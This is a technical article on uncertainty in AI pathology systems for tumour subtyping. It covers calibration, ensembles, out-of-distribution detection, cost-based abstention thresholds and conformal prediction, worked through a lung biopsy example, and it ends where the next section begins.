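Better studies can move a type from "never" to "probable", but only a change in the WHO definition can move it to "may be named". Both sides of the dispute are therefore partly right, since the definition determines whether the type can be named and the model's accuracy determines whether its opinion is worth reporting. The classes stay the same in a hospital that cannot run the test. The system would still report a probable type there, and the pathologist would record the case as NOS (not otherwise specified).

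The example biopsy falls in the middle class because its cells show neither glands nor keratin. The system may report non-small-cell carcinoma and should ask for stains. Whether 0.62 is high enough to add "probably adenocarcinoma" depends on a threshold covered in a later section.

Developers should record the WHO edition behind each entry and sort the entries again when a new edition appears. Before 2021, glioblastoma would have belonged in the top class. A system still using the pre-2021 list would misdiagnose some patients with *IDH*-mutant astrocytoma with high confidence.

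## Measuring how sure the system is

The example biopsy's 0.62 for adenocarcinoma is a usable confidence only if about 62 of every 100 cases that receive this number turn out to be adenocarcinoma. Neural networks often fail this test, usually because they are overconfident, which is partly a result of how they are trained. Training raises the probability that the network gives to the correct label of each training slide. Once the network ranks the correct diagnosis first on nearly all of those slides, it can still improve its training result by scaling up all its scores. Doubling the example's scores from 2.52, 1.89 and 0 to 5.04, 3.78 and 0 raises the probability of adenocarcinoma from 0.62 to 0.78, although the evidence in the slide is unchanged.

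### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. To check this, developers need slides that the model did not train on, with diagnoses confirmed by the stain or molecular test that defines the subtype. They sort the slides into bins by confidence, then compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right. A reliability diagram plots these pairs, with confidence along the bottom and accuracy up the side. The points lie on the diagonal if the model is perfectly calibrated and below it if the model is overconfident.

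Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|,$$

where $N$ is the number of slides, $n_b$ the number in bin $b$, $\text{acc}_b$ the share of right answers there and $\text{conf}_b$ the average confidence. Suppose a laboratory tests the lung model on 100 biopsies and uses three bins.

| Confidence | Slides | Average confidence | Right answers | Share right | Gap |
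|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.70 | 30 | 0.62 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 0.70 to 0.90 | 30 | 0.80 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.90 to 1.00 | 40 | 0.96 | 36 | 0.90 | 0.06 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.3 × 0.12 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.06 = 0.09. The model's confidence exceeds its accuracy in all three bins, by nine percentage points on average.

A test of this size gives little information about a single bin. With 15 right answers out of 30, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.32 to 0.68, which includes 0.62. Estimating the rate to within about ten percentage points would take roughly 100 slides in that bin alone.

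A low ECE also does not make a model useful, because a program that ignored the slide and always gave the usual odds of each lung tumour subtype could have a low ECE. Developers therefore need a second measure of whether wrong answers receive lower confidence than right ones. They can express this as an area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

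ECE can also hide the cases that matter most here. If a model is too modest about easy tumours and too confident about look-alikes, the two errors can cancel within a bin. Developers should calculate it separately for each look-alike group. (The calibration of the brain tumour model Hetairos comes up under "Reporting a tumour family and a short list instead".)

The usual repair for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides every score by the same number $T$ before the softmax:

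$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Developers run the finished model on slides held back from training and choose the $T$ that gives the correct diagnoses the highest probability overall. A $T$ above 1 lowers the confidence. With $T = 1.5$, the example's probabilities become 0.54, 0.36 and 0.10. Temperature scaling never changes which diagnosis ranks first, so it cannot make the model more accurate. A single $T$ also cannot correct a model that is overconfident about one tumour type and underconfident about another.

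### When the mix of tumours changes

A model can be well calibrated at one hospital and badly calibrated at the next. Its probabilities reflect the evidence on the slide and also how common each diagnosis was in the training data. Suppose the lung model was trained on 58% adenocarcinoma, 34% squamous carcinoma and 8% other tumours, and is well calibrated for that mix. A second hospital has the first two shares reversed, perhaps because more of its patients smoke heavily. If each tumour type looks the same in both places, the correct probability at the second hospital is

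$$p'_k = \frac{p_k\,\pi'_k/\pi_k}{\sum_j p_j\,\pi'_j/\pi_j},$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of diagnosis $k$ in the training data and $\pi'_k$ its share at the new hospital. For the example biopsy, this gives 0.37 for adenocarcinoma, 0.58 for squamous carcinoma and 0.05 for anything else. Squamous carcinoma is now the more likely diagnosis, but the unadjusted model would still report adenocarcinoma at 0.62. Temperature scaling would not help, because the order has to change.

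The hospital could estimate its own mix from past signed reports, counting only the kind of case the model will receive, and apply the formula. If pathologists use the model only for biopsies they find difficult, the hospital would need to count only those, because their mix may differ a lot from that of all lung tumours. The formula also fails if the slides look different because of another scanner or staining method. The hospital then has to recalibrate the model on its own confirmed cases.

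### Repeated runs of one model

Calibration adjusts the confidence score that a model already produces. Other methods gather more evidence of uncertainty. The one that takes the least computation is to run the same network many times with small random changes and measure how much the answer varies. In Monte Carlo dropout, for example, the software switches off a random fraction of the network's units on each run.

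Dolezal, Srisuwananukorn and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty-informed deep learning models enable high-confidence predictions for digital histopathology*, applied dropout to the same two tumour types as in the example. They trained networks on up to 941 slides of lung adenocarcinoma and squamous carcinoma from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public American collection. Each tile goes through the network 30 times. The average of the 30 outputs is the tile's prediction, and their standard deviation is its uncertainty. The software discards tiles above an uncertainty cut-off and averages the uncertainty of the rest. If this average is below a second cut-off, the slide's answer counts as high-confidence.

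Each cut-off is the value that best separates right predictions from wrong ones. Dolezal and colleagues set both cut-offs from the training slides alone and left them unchanged. Earlier studies had chosen theirs after seeing the uncertainties in the validation data, which a hospital cannot do for patients it has not yet diagnosed.

On an outside collection from a national consortium called CPTAC, the largest model was 85.3% accurate for all patients and 97.5% accurate for those with high-confidence answers. On a second outside collection, 150 adenocarcinomas and 40 squamous carcinomas from the Mayo Clinic, it was 94.1% accurate for all patients and 100% accurate for those with high-confidence answers. Depending on how many slides the model had trained on, 66% to 100% of CPTAC patients and 71% to 95% of Mayo patients received a high-confidence answer.

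Correcting for the tumour mix is often not enough, because the formula in the previous section assumes that the model misreads the same share of each subtype at every hospital. Without cut-offs, the model misread about 20% of the adenocarcinomas and 9% of the squamous carcinomas in the CPTAC collection, but about 3% and 18% at the Mayo Clinic.

Two pathologists also examined the most and least certain tiles from one adenocarcinoma. All 25 of the most certain tiles showed clear adenocarcinoma, while most of the 25 least certain lacked clear glands. A biopsy without glands or keratin, such as the example, would probably fall into the low-confidence group, where the best model's area under the curve on the CPTAC cases was only 0.75. When one tumour type outnumbered the other by ten to one in training, high-confidence answers were no better than the rest.

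*nnMIL* (Luo, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) gets repeated predictions without dropout. It starts from a pathology foundation model, a pretrained network that turns each tile into a list of numbers. A classifier then makes a separate prediction from each of many overlapping subsets of the data describing a slide. The average of these predictions is the answer, and the variation among them is the measure of uncertainty.

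On a set of colorectal slides, setting aside the most uncertain 10% cut the error rate from 5.0% on all slides to 2.0% on the rest. In a batch of 1,000 slides, that would mean 50 errors, with 32 among the 100 slides set aside and 18 among the other 900. The model would have been right about the other 68 slides set aside. The method also helped predict *IDH* mutations in brain tumours, where setting aside the most uncertain quarter of cases raised the area under the curve from 0.863 to 0.916.

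### Disagreement between models

Repeated runs of one model can agree closely and still be wrong. If the foundation model misses a feature of the tissue, every run uses the same incomplete description. An ensemble partly avoids this problem by combining several separately trained models.

Averaging the models' probabilities can hide disagreement between them. If five models assess the example biopsy, all five might give 0.62, 0.33 and 0.05. Alternatively, three might give 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and two might give 0.20, 0.75 and 0.05. The average is the same in both cases, but in the second the models disagree about the diagnosis.

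A standard formula separates these situations. It uses entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, which is zero when one diagnosis has all the probability and highest when the probability is evenly spread. For $M$ models with probabilities $p^{(m)}$ and average $\bar p$,

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H\bigl(p^{(m)}\bigr)}_{\text{doubt within each model}} + \underbrace{\text{the remainder}}_{\text{disagreement between models}}.$$

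The total uncertainty is 0.81 in both scenarios. All of it is uncertainty within the individual models when they agree, but when they split three to two, 0.51 is uncertainty within the models and 0.30 is disagreement between them.

Tchokponhoue, Idri and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Pathology Foundation Models via Deep Mutual Learning*, built a system called DICE from five pathology foundation models, each with its own classifier. During training, each classifier is penalised for differing from the correct label and, through a second penalty called mutual learning, for differing from the other four classifiers. A third penalty brings the models' descriptions of each slide closer together. The researchers proved that the mutual learning penalty sets an upper limit on the disagreement term, so training that lowers the penalty also lowers the limit.

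The theorem also suggests a risk in training models to agree. Their disagreement can reveal a difficult case, and this training may remove that warning along with the noise. Tchokponhoue and colleagues acknowledge that too much alignment may harm the uncertainty estimate.

DICE did better than the alternatives on one of three datasets. For grading prostate cancer, it scored 76.6% on F1, a measure that balances missed and false calls, compared with 72.8% for the best single model and 73.4% for a plain average of five separately trained models. When a slide it graded wrongly was compared with one it graded correctly, DICE gave the wrongly graded slide higher uncertainty about 82% of the time. On two datasets for finding breast cancer in lymph nodes, plain averaging did about as well, with F1 scores of 96.2% and 78.9% against 96.4% and 77.2% for DICE, and its probabilities were about as accurate.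 The differences on these two datasets are within the variation between training runs.

A plain average also proved hard to beat on accuracy in a November 2026 study, *When Foundation Models Disagree* by Shen, Wang and colleagues. Their system, CALIFUSE, leaves the trained models alone and calculates a new confidence score from two kinds of evidence:

- It takes a vote among the models. If all agree, it uses the probabilities of the most confident one. If only some agree, it averages the two most confident in the majority, and if all differ, it averages everything. It then converts the entropy of the result into a score between 0 and 1.
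- It measures how much the predictions from different parts of the slide's data vary, across all the models. This captures conflicts that the vote misses, though it also rises when one model finds different things in different parts of the slide.

The final confidence is the average of the two scores. The researchers tested the system on seven tasks with five foundation models. The table compares the system with plain averaging on the five tasks closest to tumour subtyping. "Error ranking" is the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, and "accuracy" gives each tumour type equal weight.

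| Task | ECE: average | ECE: CALIFUSE | Error ranking: average | Error ranking: CALIFUSE | Accuracy: average | Accuracy: CALIFUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney cancer, 3 types | 0.034 | 0.042 | 0.641 | 0.851 | 0.957 | 0.956 |
| Glioma, 4 classes by *IDH* and 1p/19q | 0.129 | 0.072 | 0.706 | 0.823 | 0.745 | 0.741 |
| Sarcoma, 6 types | 0.335 | 0.175 | 0.525 | 0.665 | 0.644 | 0.639 |
| Brain tumours, 11 groups | 0.036 | 0.035 | 0.746 | 0.882 | 0.931 | 0.931 |
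| Brain tumours, 30 types | 0.190 | 0.076 | 0.587 | 0.778 | 0.752 | 0.753 |

Plain averaging was as accurate as CALIFUSE throughout and better calibrated on kidney cancer, but CALIFUSE was better at identifying errors on every task. A system needs that ability to decide when to withhold a subtype, so the extra step looks worthwhile. Sarcoma remained difficult, with a score of 0.665, meaning that a wrong answer received higher confidence than a right one about a third of the time.

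The ECE figures are less convincing evidence for CALIFUSE. Plain averaging mostly left the models underconfident, and a temperature below 1 might have corrected much of that, but the researchers did not apply temperature scaling to either method. CALIFUSE's score is also not designed to be the probability of being right. If the vote produced the example's 0.62, 0.33 and 0.05, the entropy part of the score would be only 0.26. Shen and colleagues suggest adding temperature scaling when a hospital needs literal probabilities.

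Each extra foundation model also adds computing work. A laboratory with one reliable model could reasonably start with nnMIL's repeated predictions and add other models only if they help it find more errors on its own slides.

### Tumours the model was never taught

All of these methods start from a fixed list of diagnoses, and a tumour outside the list still gets a name from it. Dolezal and colleagues measured how often this happens with high confidence by giving their lung model 4,015 slides of tumours from other organs, none of them adenocarcinoma or squamous carcinoma. The model correctly rated 78.5% of the slides low-confidence. It wrongly labelled the other 862 with high confidence as one of the two lung cancers, in nearly equal numbers.

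Ordinary softmax confidence can perform much worse. In *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images*, Kahya, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on the same two lung cancers and set the confidence cut-off so that 95% of lung slides passed. Between 77% and 85% of slides from six outside collections also passed, including 84% of glioblastoma slides, which look very little like lung cancer. Their classifier was a larger network than pathology systems normally use at this step, so the exact rates may not carry over to other systems. In all of them, though, softmax confidence does not reflect whether a slide fits any of the subtypes well.

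Out-of-distribution detection asks whether a slide resembles the training data at all. One approach is to estimate how densely the training slides cluster around a given point in the space of slide descriptions, and a normalizing flow can do this. It is a network that learns a reversible transformation $f$, which turns the irregular cloud of training descriptions into a simple bell-shaped one. For a new slide with description $h$, the software transforms $h$, looks up its density under the bell curve, and corrects for how much the transformation stretches or squeezes space at that point:

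$$\log p(h) = \log \mathcal{N}\bigl(f(h)\bigr) + \log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\right|.$$

Suppose each slide is represented by a single number, and that across the training slides these numbers have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, so that $f(h) = (h-5)/2$. A new slide with a value of 6 transforms to 0.5, near the centre of the bell curve. A slide with a value of 13 transforms to 4, far out in the tail, where the density is about 2,600 times lower than at 0.5. The system can send the second slide to a pathologist whatever its softmax probabilities are.

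PICTURE, which distinguishes glioblastoma from primary central nervous system lymphoma, includes a normalizing flow to measure how sure it is. According to Tchokponhoue and colleagues, it also combines several foundation models, an ensemble, and Bayesian inference guided by typical examples of each tumour. HealthDay's *Artificial Intelligence Tool Can Differentiate Glioblastomas From CNS Lymphoma* (2025) reports that the design allows for errors in both the training labels and the predictions.

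PICTURE's developers tested it on 2,141 slides, including frozen sections. Pesheva reports that it told the two tumours apart more than 98% of the time, and did so in five groups of patients from different hospitals. Human specialists misdiagnosed some difficult tumour types 38% of the time, and PICTURE got all of those cases right. It also identified samples from 67 cancers of the brain and nervous system that were neither gliomas nor lymphomas.

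The last result matters most for withholding a subtype, and it is the hardest to judge because Pesheva gives the number of cancer types but not the rate of missed cases. A system could recognise some samples of all 67 types and still miss many others. Most of the samples came from white patients. PICTURE also names only two tumours, so a system that names more would need its own evidence.

### Learning what is common

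Anomaly detection uses a related idea but does not need a list of diagnoses. A model learns what the common findings look like and gives a high score to anything that departs from them. Dippel and colleagues (2024) tested this on stomach and colon biopsies in *AI-based Anomaly Detection for Clinical-Grade Histopathological Diagnostics*. Ten common findings make up about 90% of these cases, and 56 rarer ones make up the rest.

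The study's best method, outlier exposure, trains a network to separate tiles showing the common findings from tiles of other organs, such as prostate, kidney and liver. The other organs stand in for the rare stomach and colon diseases, none of which appear in training, and the network learns a tight boundary around the common findings. A slide's anomaly score is the average score of the highest-scoring 10% of its tiles, so a small abnormal area can still raise it.

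At the Charité hospital in Berlin, the area under the curve for detecting rare findings was 0.95 in the stomach and 0.91 in the colon. On slides from Munich, made with a different scanner, the figures were 0.945 and 0.859. Cancers, including lymphomas and melanomas that had spread to the gut, received the highest scores.

The model missed pseudomelanosis coli, a harmless brown discoloration of the colon, and intestinal spirochaetosis, an infection that appears as a thin fuzzy line of bacteria on the colon's surface. It also did poorly on collagenous and lymphocytic colitis, two subtle kinds of inflammation. Pathologists usually need special stains to diagnose the infection and both kinds of colitis, so the model tended to fail where the routine slide held little evidence.

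These misses reduced how much work the system could save. With a cut-off low enough to catch every rare finding, the system could clear 36% of stomach cases but only 4% of colon cases. Leaving out the two missed conditions raised the colon figure to 22%. Unlike Dolezal and colleagues, the researchers chose this cut-off on the same cases they used to report the result, so a new hospital should expect some misses at the same setting.

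Detection is also harder when the unfamiliar tumour resembles the familiar ones. Dippel and colleagues cite a study of models trained to find breast cancer in lymph nodes, where the best model had an area under the curve of 0.81 for recognising a lymphoma as unfamiliar. Kahya and colleagues found a similar pattern in the lung. Their method, ZIO, measures how closely a slide matches reference points for the known diagnoses, each built from a text description and one example slide. With the cut-off set to accept 95% of lung slides, it wrongly accepted only 5% of glioblastomas. Its area under the curve was about 0.97 for non-cancerous lung disease but 0.87 for rare lung cancers, such as small-cell and large-cell carcinoma. The next best method reached 0.80 on the rare cancers.

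### Two kinds of uncertainty

When the model's confidence in a slide is low, the right response may depend on the cause. If the tumour is a look-alike, the model has been trained on the candidate subtypes, but the slide doesn't contain enough information to tell them apart. More training on H&E slides would not help, but another stain or a molecular test would. Researchers call this aleatoric or data uncertainty. If the tumour is unfamiliar, the model has been trained on too few examples of it, and a pathologist may recognise it from the same slide. This is epistemic or model uncertainty. In practice, a blurred or badly stained slide belongs with the second kind, because the first step is to make a better slide.

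In practice, the two parts of the entropy formula mostly rise and fall together, although they seem to measure different things. Tchokponhoue and colleagues call the doubt within each model "data uncertainty" and the disagreement between models "model uncertainty". Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, compared 19 uncertainty methods on ordinary photographs. For the 12 methods that allow this split, the rank correlation between the two parts was between 0.78 and 0.99, where 1 means that both put the images in exactly the same order. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in training, but they estimated that this could explain a correlation of at most 0.45.

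A better pair of signals was a classifier's ordinary confidence and the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's description lies from the training examples, allowing for how widely those examples spread. The classifier's confidence partly reflected how much human labellers disagreed about an image. The distance was unrelated to that disagreement but was the best method for detecting corrupted images. The correlation between the two signals was 0.15. However, the researchers had tuned the distance on the same type and strength of corruption that they used for the test, and its advantage disappeared when they increased the strength.

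Given such results, *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in AI agents that use language models, recommends starting from the task, such as deciding when to abstain, and choosing estimates that help with it, even if each one doesn't measure a single kind of uncertainty. In tumour diagnosis, the task is to choose between requesting a further test, a better slide or an expert opinion, and a system can do this with three checks.

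The first check looks for blur, pen marks and too little tumour on the slide. An anomaly detector cannot replace it, because Dippel and colleagues' model often ignored such faults or marked only part of them. They count this as an advantage, since faults are common and would otherwise cause false alarms. The second check measures how familiar the slide is to the system, using a distance or a normalizing flow. The third measures how widely probability is spread across the listed diagnoses, and any disagreement between models.

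| Slide quality | Familiarity | Probabilities | Likely reason | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Any | Any | The image is unreliable | Rescan, or cut and stain a new section |
| Good | Low | Any | The tumour may be outside the list | Expert review |
| Good | High | Split between known look-alikes, models agree | The slide lacks the evidence | Ancillary test |
| Good | High | Models disagree | Either kind of uncertainty | Expert review, then a test if needed |
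| Good | High | One diagnosis clearly ahead | Little sign of doubt | Name the subtype if its class allows |

None of the pathology studies above tested how often such a scheme picks the right response. Their evidence covers the checks one at a time. Familiarity measures work well for other organs and non-cancerous tissue and less well for rare cancers of the same organ. Dropout lowers confidence both for tissue without clear glands and for most tumours outside the list, so on its own it cannot tell an ancillary test from an expert review. (The next section returns to lung cancer with TRUECAM, a system that uses uncertainty to control the error rate.)

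If the example biopsy is a good slide that resembles the training data, and all the models give probabilities near 0.62 and 0.33, the slide probably lacks the evidence to separate the subtypes, and the tissue should be stained for TTF-1 and p40. If three models give adenocarcinoma a probability of 0.90 and two give squamous carcinoma 0.75, a pathologist should first look at the areas on which the models disagree.

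Some errors pass all three checks. Many adenocarcinomas in the lung have spread there from another organ, and they can look almost identical to one that started in the lung. Dolezal and colleagues' model gave high-confidence answers for 59% of 2,456 adenocarcinomas from other organs, and 95% of those answers were "adenocarcinoma". The researchers reasonably count these as correct because the tissue type was right. But a system that reported them as "adenocarcinoma of the lung" would give the wrong origin, and the patient could receive the wrong treatment. The model's confidence would not reveal this error, so the system must either report the origin as undetermined or ask for the patient's history and the stains that help establish it.

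## Setting the threshold for withholding a subtype

Whether a confidence of 0.62 is enough to name adenocarcinoma depends on how much harm a wrong subtype would do and how much it would cost to find out for certain. A developer can use the harm and the cost to calculate how confident a system must be before it names a subtype.

### The cost rule

Let $L$ be the cost of a wrong name and $t$ the cost of a test that settles the diagnosis. Both include harm to the patient as well as money, so $t$ covers the delay and the tissue that the test uses up. A system that names its preferred subtype with confidence $p$ is wrong with probability $1-p$, so naming costs $(1-p)L$ on average. Withholding costs $t$ whatever the tumour turns out to be. Naming is therefore cheaper only when

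$$(1-p)L < t, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > 1 - \frac{t}{L}.$$

For the lung biopsy, suppose that a wrong subtype does 20 times as much harm as a round of stains, so $t = 1$ and $L = 20$. The threshold is then 1 − 1/20 = 0.95. At a confidence of 0.62, naming adenocarcinoma would do 0.38 × 20 = 7.6 units of harm on average, against 1 for staining, so the system should withhold the subtype. Nobody can measure $L$ precisely, but the decision would change only if $L$ were below about 2.6.

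Researchers call this Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who published it in 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee et al., 2020) points out that a system can follow the rule without knowing its exact probabilities, because the decision depends only on which side of the threshold its confidence falls. Confidences of 0.97 and 0.99 lead to the same action, so calibration matters most near the threshold. In the previous section's invented test of 100 lung biopsies, the 40 answers with an average confidence of 0.96 were right only 90% of the time. Naming those tumours would carry an expected loss of 0.10 × 20 = 2 each, twice the loss from staining them.

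The threshold also depends on the test. If a share $e$ of tested cases still get a wrong subtype, the expected loss from withholding is $t + eL$ and the threshold falls to $1 - t/L - e$. With $e = 0.03$, it would be 0.92. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) uses the same two quantities, a review cost and an expert error rate, to derive break-even points for passing a case to a human. For a needle biopsy, $t$ may be higher than the price of the stains alone because the tissue is scarce. If that raised $t$ to 3, the threshold would be 0.85.

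Some mistakes may also be more harmful than others. Calling a squamous tumour adenocarcinoma risks fatal bleeding, while the reverse mistake risks missing a better drug. Let $L_{jk}$ be the harm of naming subtype $k$ when the truth is $j$. The expected harm of naming $k$ is then $\sum_j p_j L_{jk}$, and the system should name the subtype with the lowest expected harm only if that harm is below $t$.

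Suppose that calling a squamous tumour adenocarcinoma has a loss of 30, calling an adenocarcinoma squamous has a loss of 10, and giving either name to some other tumour has a loss of 20. For the example biopsy, the expected loss is 0.33 × 30 + 0.05 × 20 = 10.9 for naming adenocarcinoma and 0.62 × 10 + 0.05 × 20 = 7.2 for naming squamous carcinoma. Staining, with a loss of 1, is still by far the best choice. But if the laboratory had no stains and the system had to name a subtype, squamous carcinoma would have the lower expected loss, although adenocarcinoma is nearly twice as likely.

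If the tumour could only be one of these two subtypes, the unequal costs would give two confidence thresholds, about 0.97 (1 − 1/30) for naming adenocarcinoma and 0.90 (1 − 1/10) for naming squamous carcinoma. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that nobody has the exact probabilities that Chow's rule requires, and describes an alternative that finds two thresholds from a classifier's results on real cases.

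The figures of 30 and 10 are invented, and an oncologist could argue for reversing them, because a missed targeted drug can also shorten a life. The doctors who treat these patients should agree on how much harm to assign to each error before anyone sees how the thresholds affect the system's results.

The example biopsy needs stains regardless of the system's confidence, so the threshold determines only whether the report may add "probably adenocarcinoma". The system's confidence is 0.62, far below any of these thresholds, so the report should leave that phrase out.

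### Error against answer rate

Developers can check a threshold, or choose one directly, on cases with confirmed diagnoses. They sort the cases from most to least confident and let the system name the subtype for the first case, then the first two, and so on. At each step they record the answer rate, which is the share of cases named so far, and the error rate, which is the share of those names that are wrong. Most papers call the plot of error rate against answer rate the risk-coverage curve, because they use "coverage" for the answer rate. If confidence is informative, the error rate is low at the left, where the system names only its most confident cases, and rises towards the right.

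*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) describes the error among named cases as an estimate of the risk of a silent failure, a wrong answer the system accepts. This error rate is the figure that matters to a patient whose report names a subtype. The invented lung test gives three points on such a curve. The last column uses $t = 1$ and $L = 20$ and assumes that stains are always right.

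| Policy | Named | Wrong | Error among named | Stained | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name every tumour | 100 | 28 | 28% | 0 | 560 |
| Name at 0.70 or above | 70 | 13 | 19% | 30 | 290 |
| Name at 0.90 or above | 40 | 4 | 10% | 60 | 140 |
| Stain every tumour | 0 | 0 | none | 100 | 100 |

At these costs, the laboratory would do better to stain every tumour than to use any of the three thresholds. A stricter threshold might still help. If the 20 most confident answers were all correct, reporting only those would cost 80.

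A laboratory can choose an operating point on the curve by setting the highest error rate it will tolerate among named cases, say 5%, and taking the largest answer rate that stays within it. If staining capacity is limited, it can fix the answer rate instead and read off the error. Neither method necessarily gives the lowest total cost, because the cost rule applies to each case separately, while the curve shows an average over all named cases. Suppose staining costs 1 and a wrong name costs 20, and a system names 100 tumours with a 1% risk of error and 50 with a 13% risk. The average error is 5%, which is within the limit, but each of the 50 riskier names has an expected cost of 2.6, more than the cost of staining. Total cost is lowest where the next case to be named would have a risk of $t/L$, and the average error there is usually well below $t/L$.

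The area under the risk-coverage curve summarises it in one number, and lower is better. Albzour and Lam (2026), in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, used this measure to compare two small neural networks with an ensemble that averages their probabilities, on the task of classifying 917 images of single cervical cells as normal or abnormal. The ensemble was about as accurate as the better single network and worse calibrated (expected calibration error 0.034 against 0.025). But its area under the curve was half as large, 0.0022 against 0.0045, because its errors were concentrated among its least confident answers. When the images were taken in order of confidence, the ensemble classified 72.8% of them before its first error, compared with 18.3% for the single network.

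These error-free answer rates are fragile, because one confident mistake determines each of them. The ensemble also missed more abnormal cells than the single network when it had to classify every image (14 against 10). Missing an abnormal cell is the more dangerous error in cervical screening, and a curve that counts all errors equally doesn't distinguish these misses from other errors.

### Conformal prediction

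Conformal prediction takes a different approach. Instead of accepting or rejecting one name, it builds a prediction set, a list of diagnoses that contains the true one at a chosen rate, such as 95%. That rate is the coverage. The method works with any classifier, even a badly calibrated one. Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*, set out the standard version, which has four steps:

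1. Hold out $n$ cases that the model did not train on, each with a confirmed diagnosis. These are the calibration cases.
2. Give each one a score, equal to 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis. A high score means the model did badly on that case.
3. Sort the scores from low to high. The cut-off is the score in position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, where $\alpha$ is the share of misses that the developers will tolerate (0.05 for 95% coverage).
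4. For a new case, score every diagnosis on the list in the same way, as 1 minus its probability. The prediction set contains each diagnosis whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

Suppose a laboratory has 19 lung biopsies with diagnoses confirmed by stains. For 95% coverage, the cut-off is the 19th smallest score (20 × 0.95 = 19), which here is the highest. That score comes from a biopsy where the model gave the true subtype a probability of only 0.29, so the cut-off is 1 − 0.29 = 0.71, and the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.29. For the example biopsy, the set contains adenocarcinoma (0.62) and squamous carcinoma (0.33) but not "anything else" (0.05). For a clearer biopsy with probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, it contains only adenocarcinoma.

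The formula uses $n+1$ because it counts the new patient along with the $n$ calibration cases. If the new case comes from the same source as the 19 calibration cases, the score of its true diagnosis is equally likely to have any rank among the 20 scores. The chance that this score is the highest, which leaves the true diagnosis outside the set, is 1 in 20. With only 18 calibration cases, the formula requires the nineteenth score in a list of 18. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) gives the convention of making the cut-off infinite in this situation, so every set includes every diagnosis.

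The system should withhold the subtype when the set contains two or more names, because it cannot exclude any of them at the chosen rate. It should also do so when the set is empty. An empty set can occur when the tumour is unlike the training data, but with this score it can also occur when an ordinary tumour resembles more than one subtype. If the model were better and the cut-off were 0.30, a diagnosis would need a probability of at least 0.70 to enter the set, and the example biopsy would get an empty set.

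A prediction set containing adenocarcinoma and squamous carcinoma is useful because pathologists know which stains separate the two. Sets are less useful for a question such as benign or malignant. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* that sets have little practical value when a task has few classes, since a set containing both of two options may give the doctor no information.

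### What the coverage guarantee leaves out

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning the calibration cases and the new case could be shuffled without changing the statistics. In practice, new patients must resemble the calibration patients in their mix of tumours, and the slides must come from similar staining and scanning. Mehrtens and colleagues trained networks to find breast cancer in lymph node slides from three hospitals. Coverage met its target on new slides from the same hospitals but fell short on slides from two others. It also fell short when they changed the proportion of cancer in the original test set. Recalibrating on 1,000 image tiles from the new hospitals restored coverage there.

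Even when exchangeability holds, the 95% is an average over all the calibration sets a laboratory might have drawn, and a laboratory normally draws only one. With 19 cases and a 95% target, real coverage falls below 90% if all 19 scores lie in the lowest 90% of possible scores, which has a probability of $0.9^{19}$, or about 13.5%. In the lung example, if the laboratory had not happened to include its worst case, and the model had given the true subtype a probability of 0.45 in the next-worst case, the prediction set for the example biopsy would have contained only adenocarcinoma.

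*A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect on image tiles of colon tissue, with a 90% target. With 10 tiles per calibration set, 19% of the sets gave less than 85% coverage. With 200 tiles, such shortfalls disappeared. According to the formula in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the standard deviation of coverage around a 95% target is about 4.8 percentage points with 19 cases, 1.5 with 200 and 0.7 with 1,000. Nineteen cases are enough to show how the method works, but a laboratory should have at least a few hundred before relying on it.

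The coverage target also does not apply separately to cases that get a single name. Mehrtens and colleagues give an example with two classes and 90% coverage. The system might name 80% of cases correctly and 10% wrongly, and list both classes for the remaining 10%. Or it might list both classes for 90% of cases and name the wrong class for all the rest. Both systems meet the target. If the system names a share $r$ of cases, coverage of $1-\alpha$ allows an error rate among them of up to $\alpha/r$. A system with 95% coverage that names half its cases could name 10% of those wrongly.

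Mehrtens and colleagues therefore recommend naming a subtype only when the system's confidence passes a threshold, chosen by a procedure that limits the error rate among named cases with a stated probability. This is the better tool for the decision, though it also needs a lot of data. If a laboratory checks 59 randomly chosen named cases and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%, but it cannot make that claim if it finds even one error among the 59.

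Prediction sets are more useful for identifying which alternatives remain. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) examined models on four breast and lung cancer tasks. When the model's first choice was wrong, the prediction set still contained the true label 79.7% of the time, and 72.6% of the time for breast cancer subtypes. These figures depend partly on the size of the sets, since a set that listed every label would always contain the true one.

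### Rare types and the overall average

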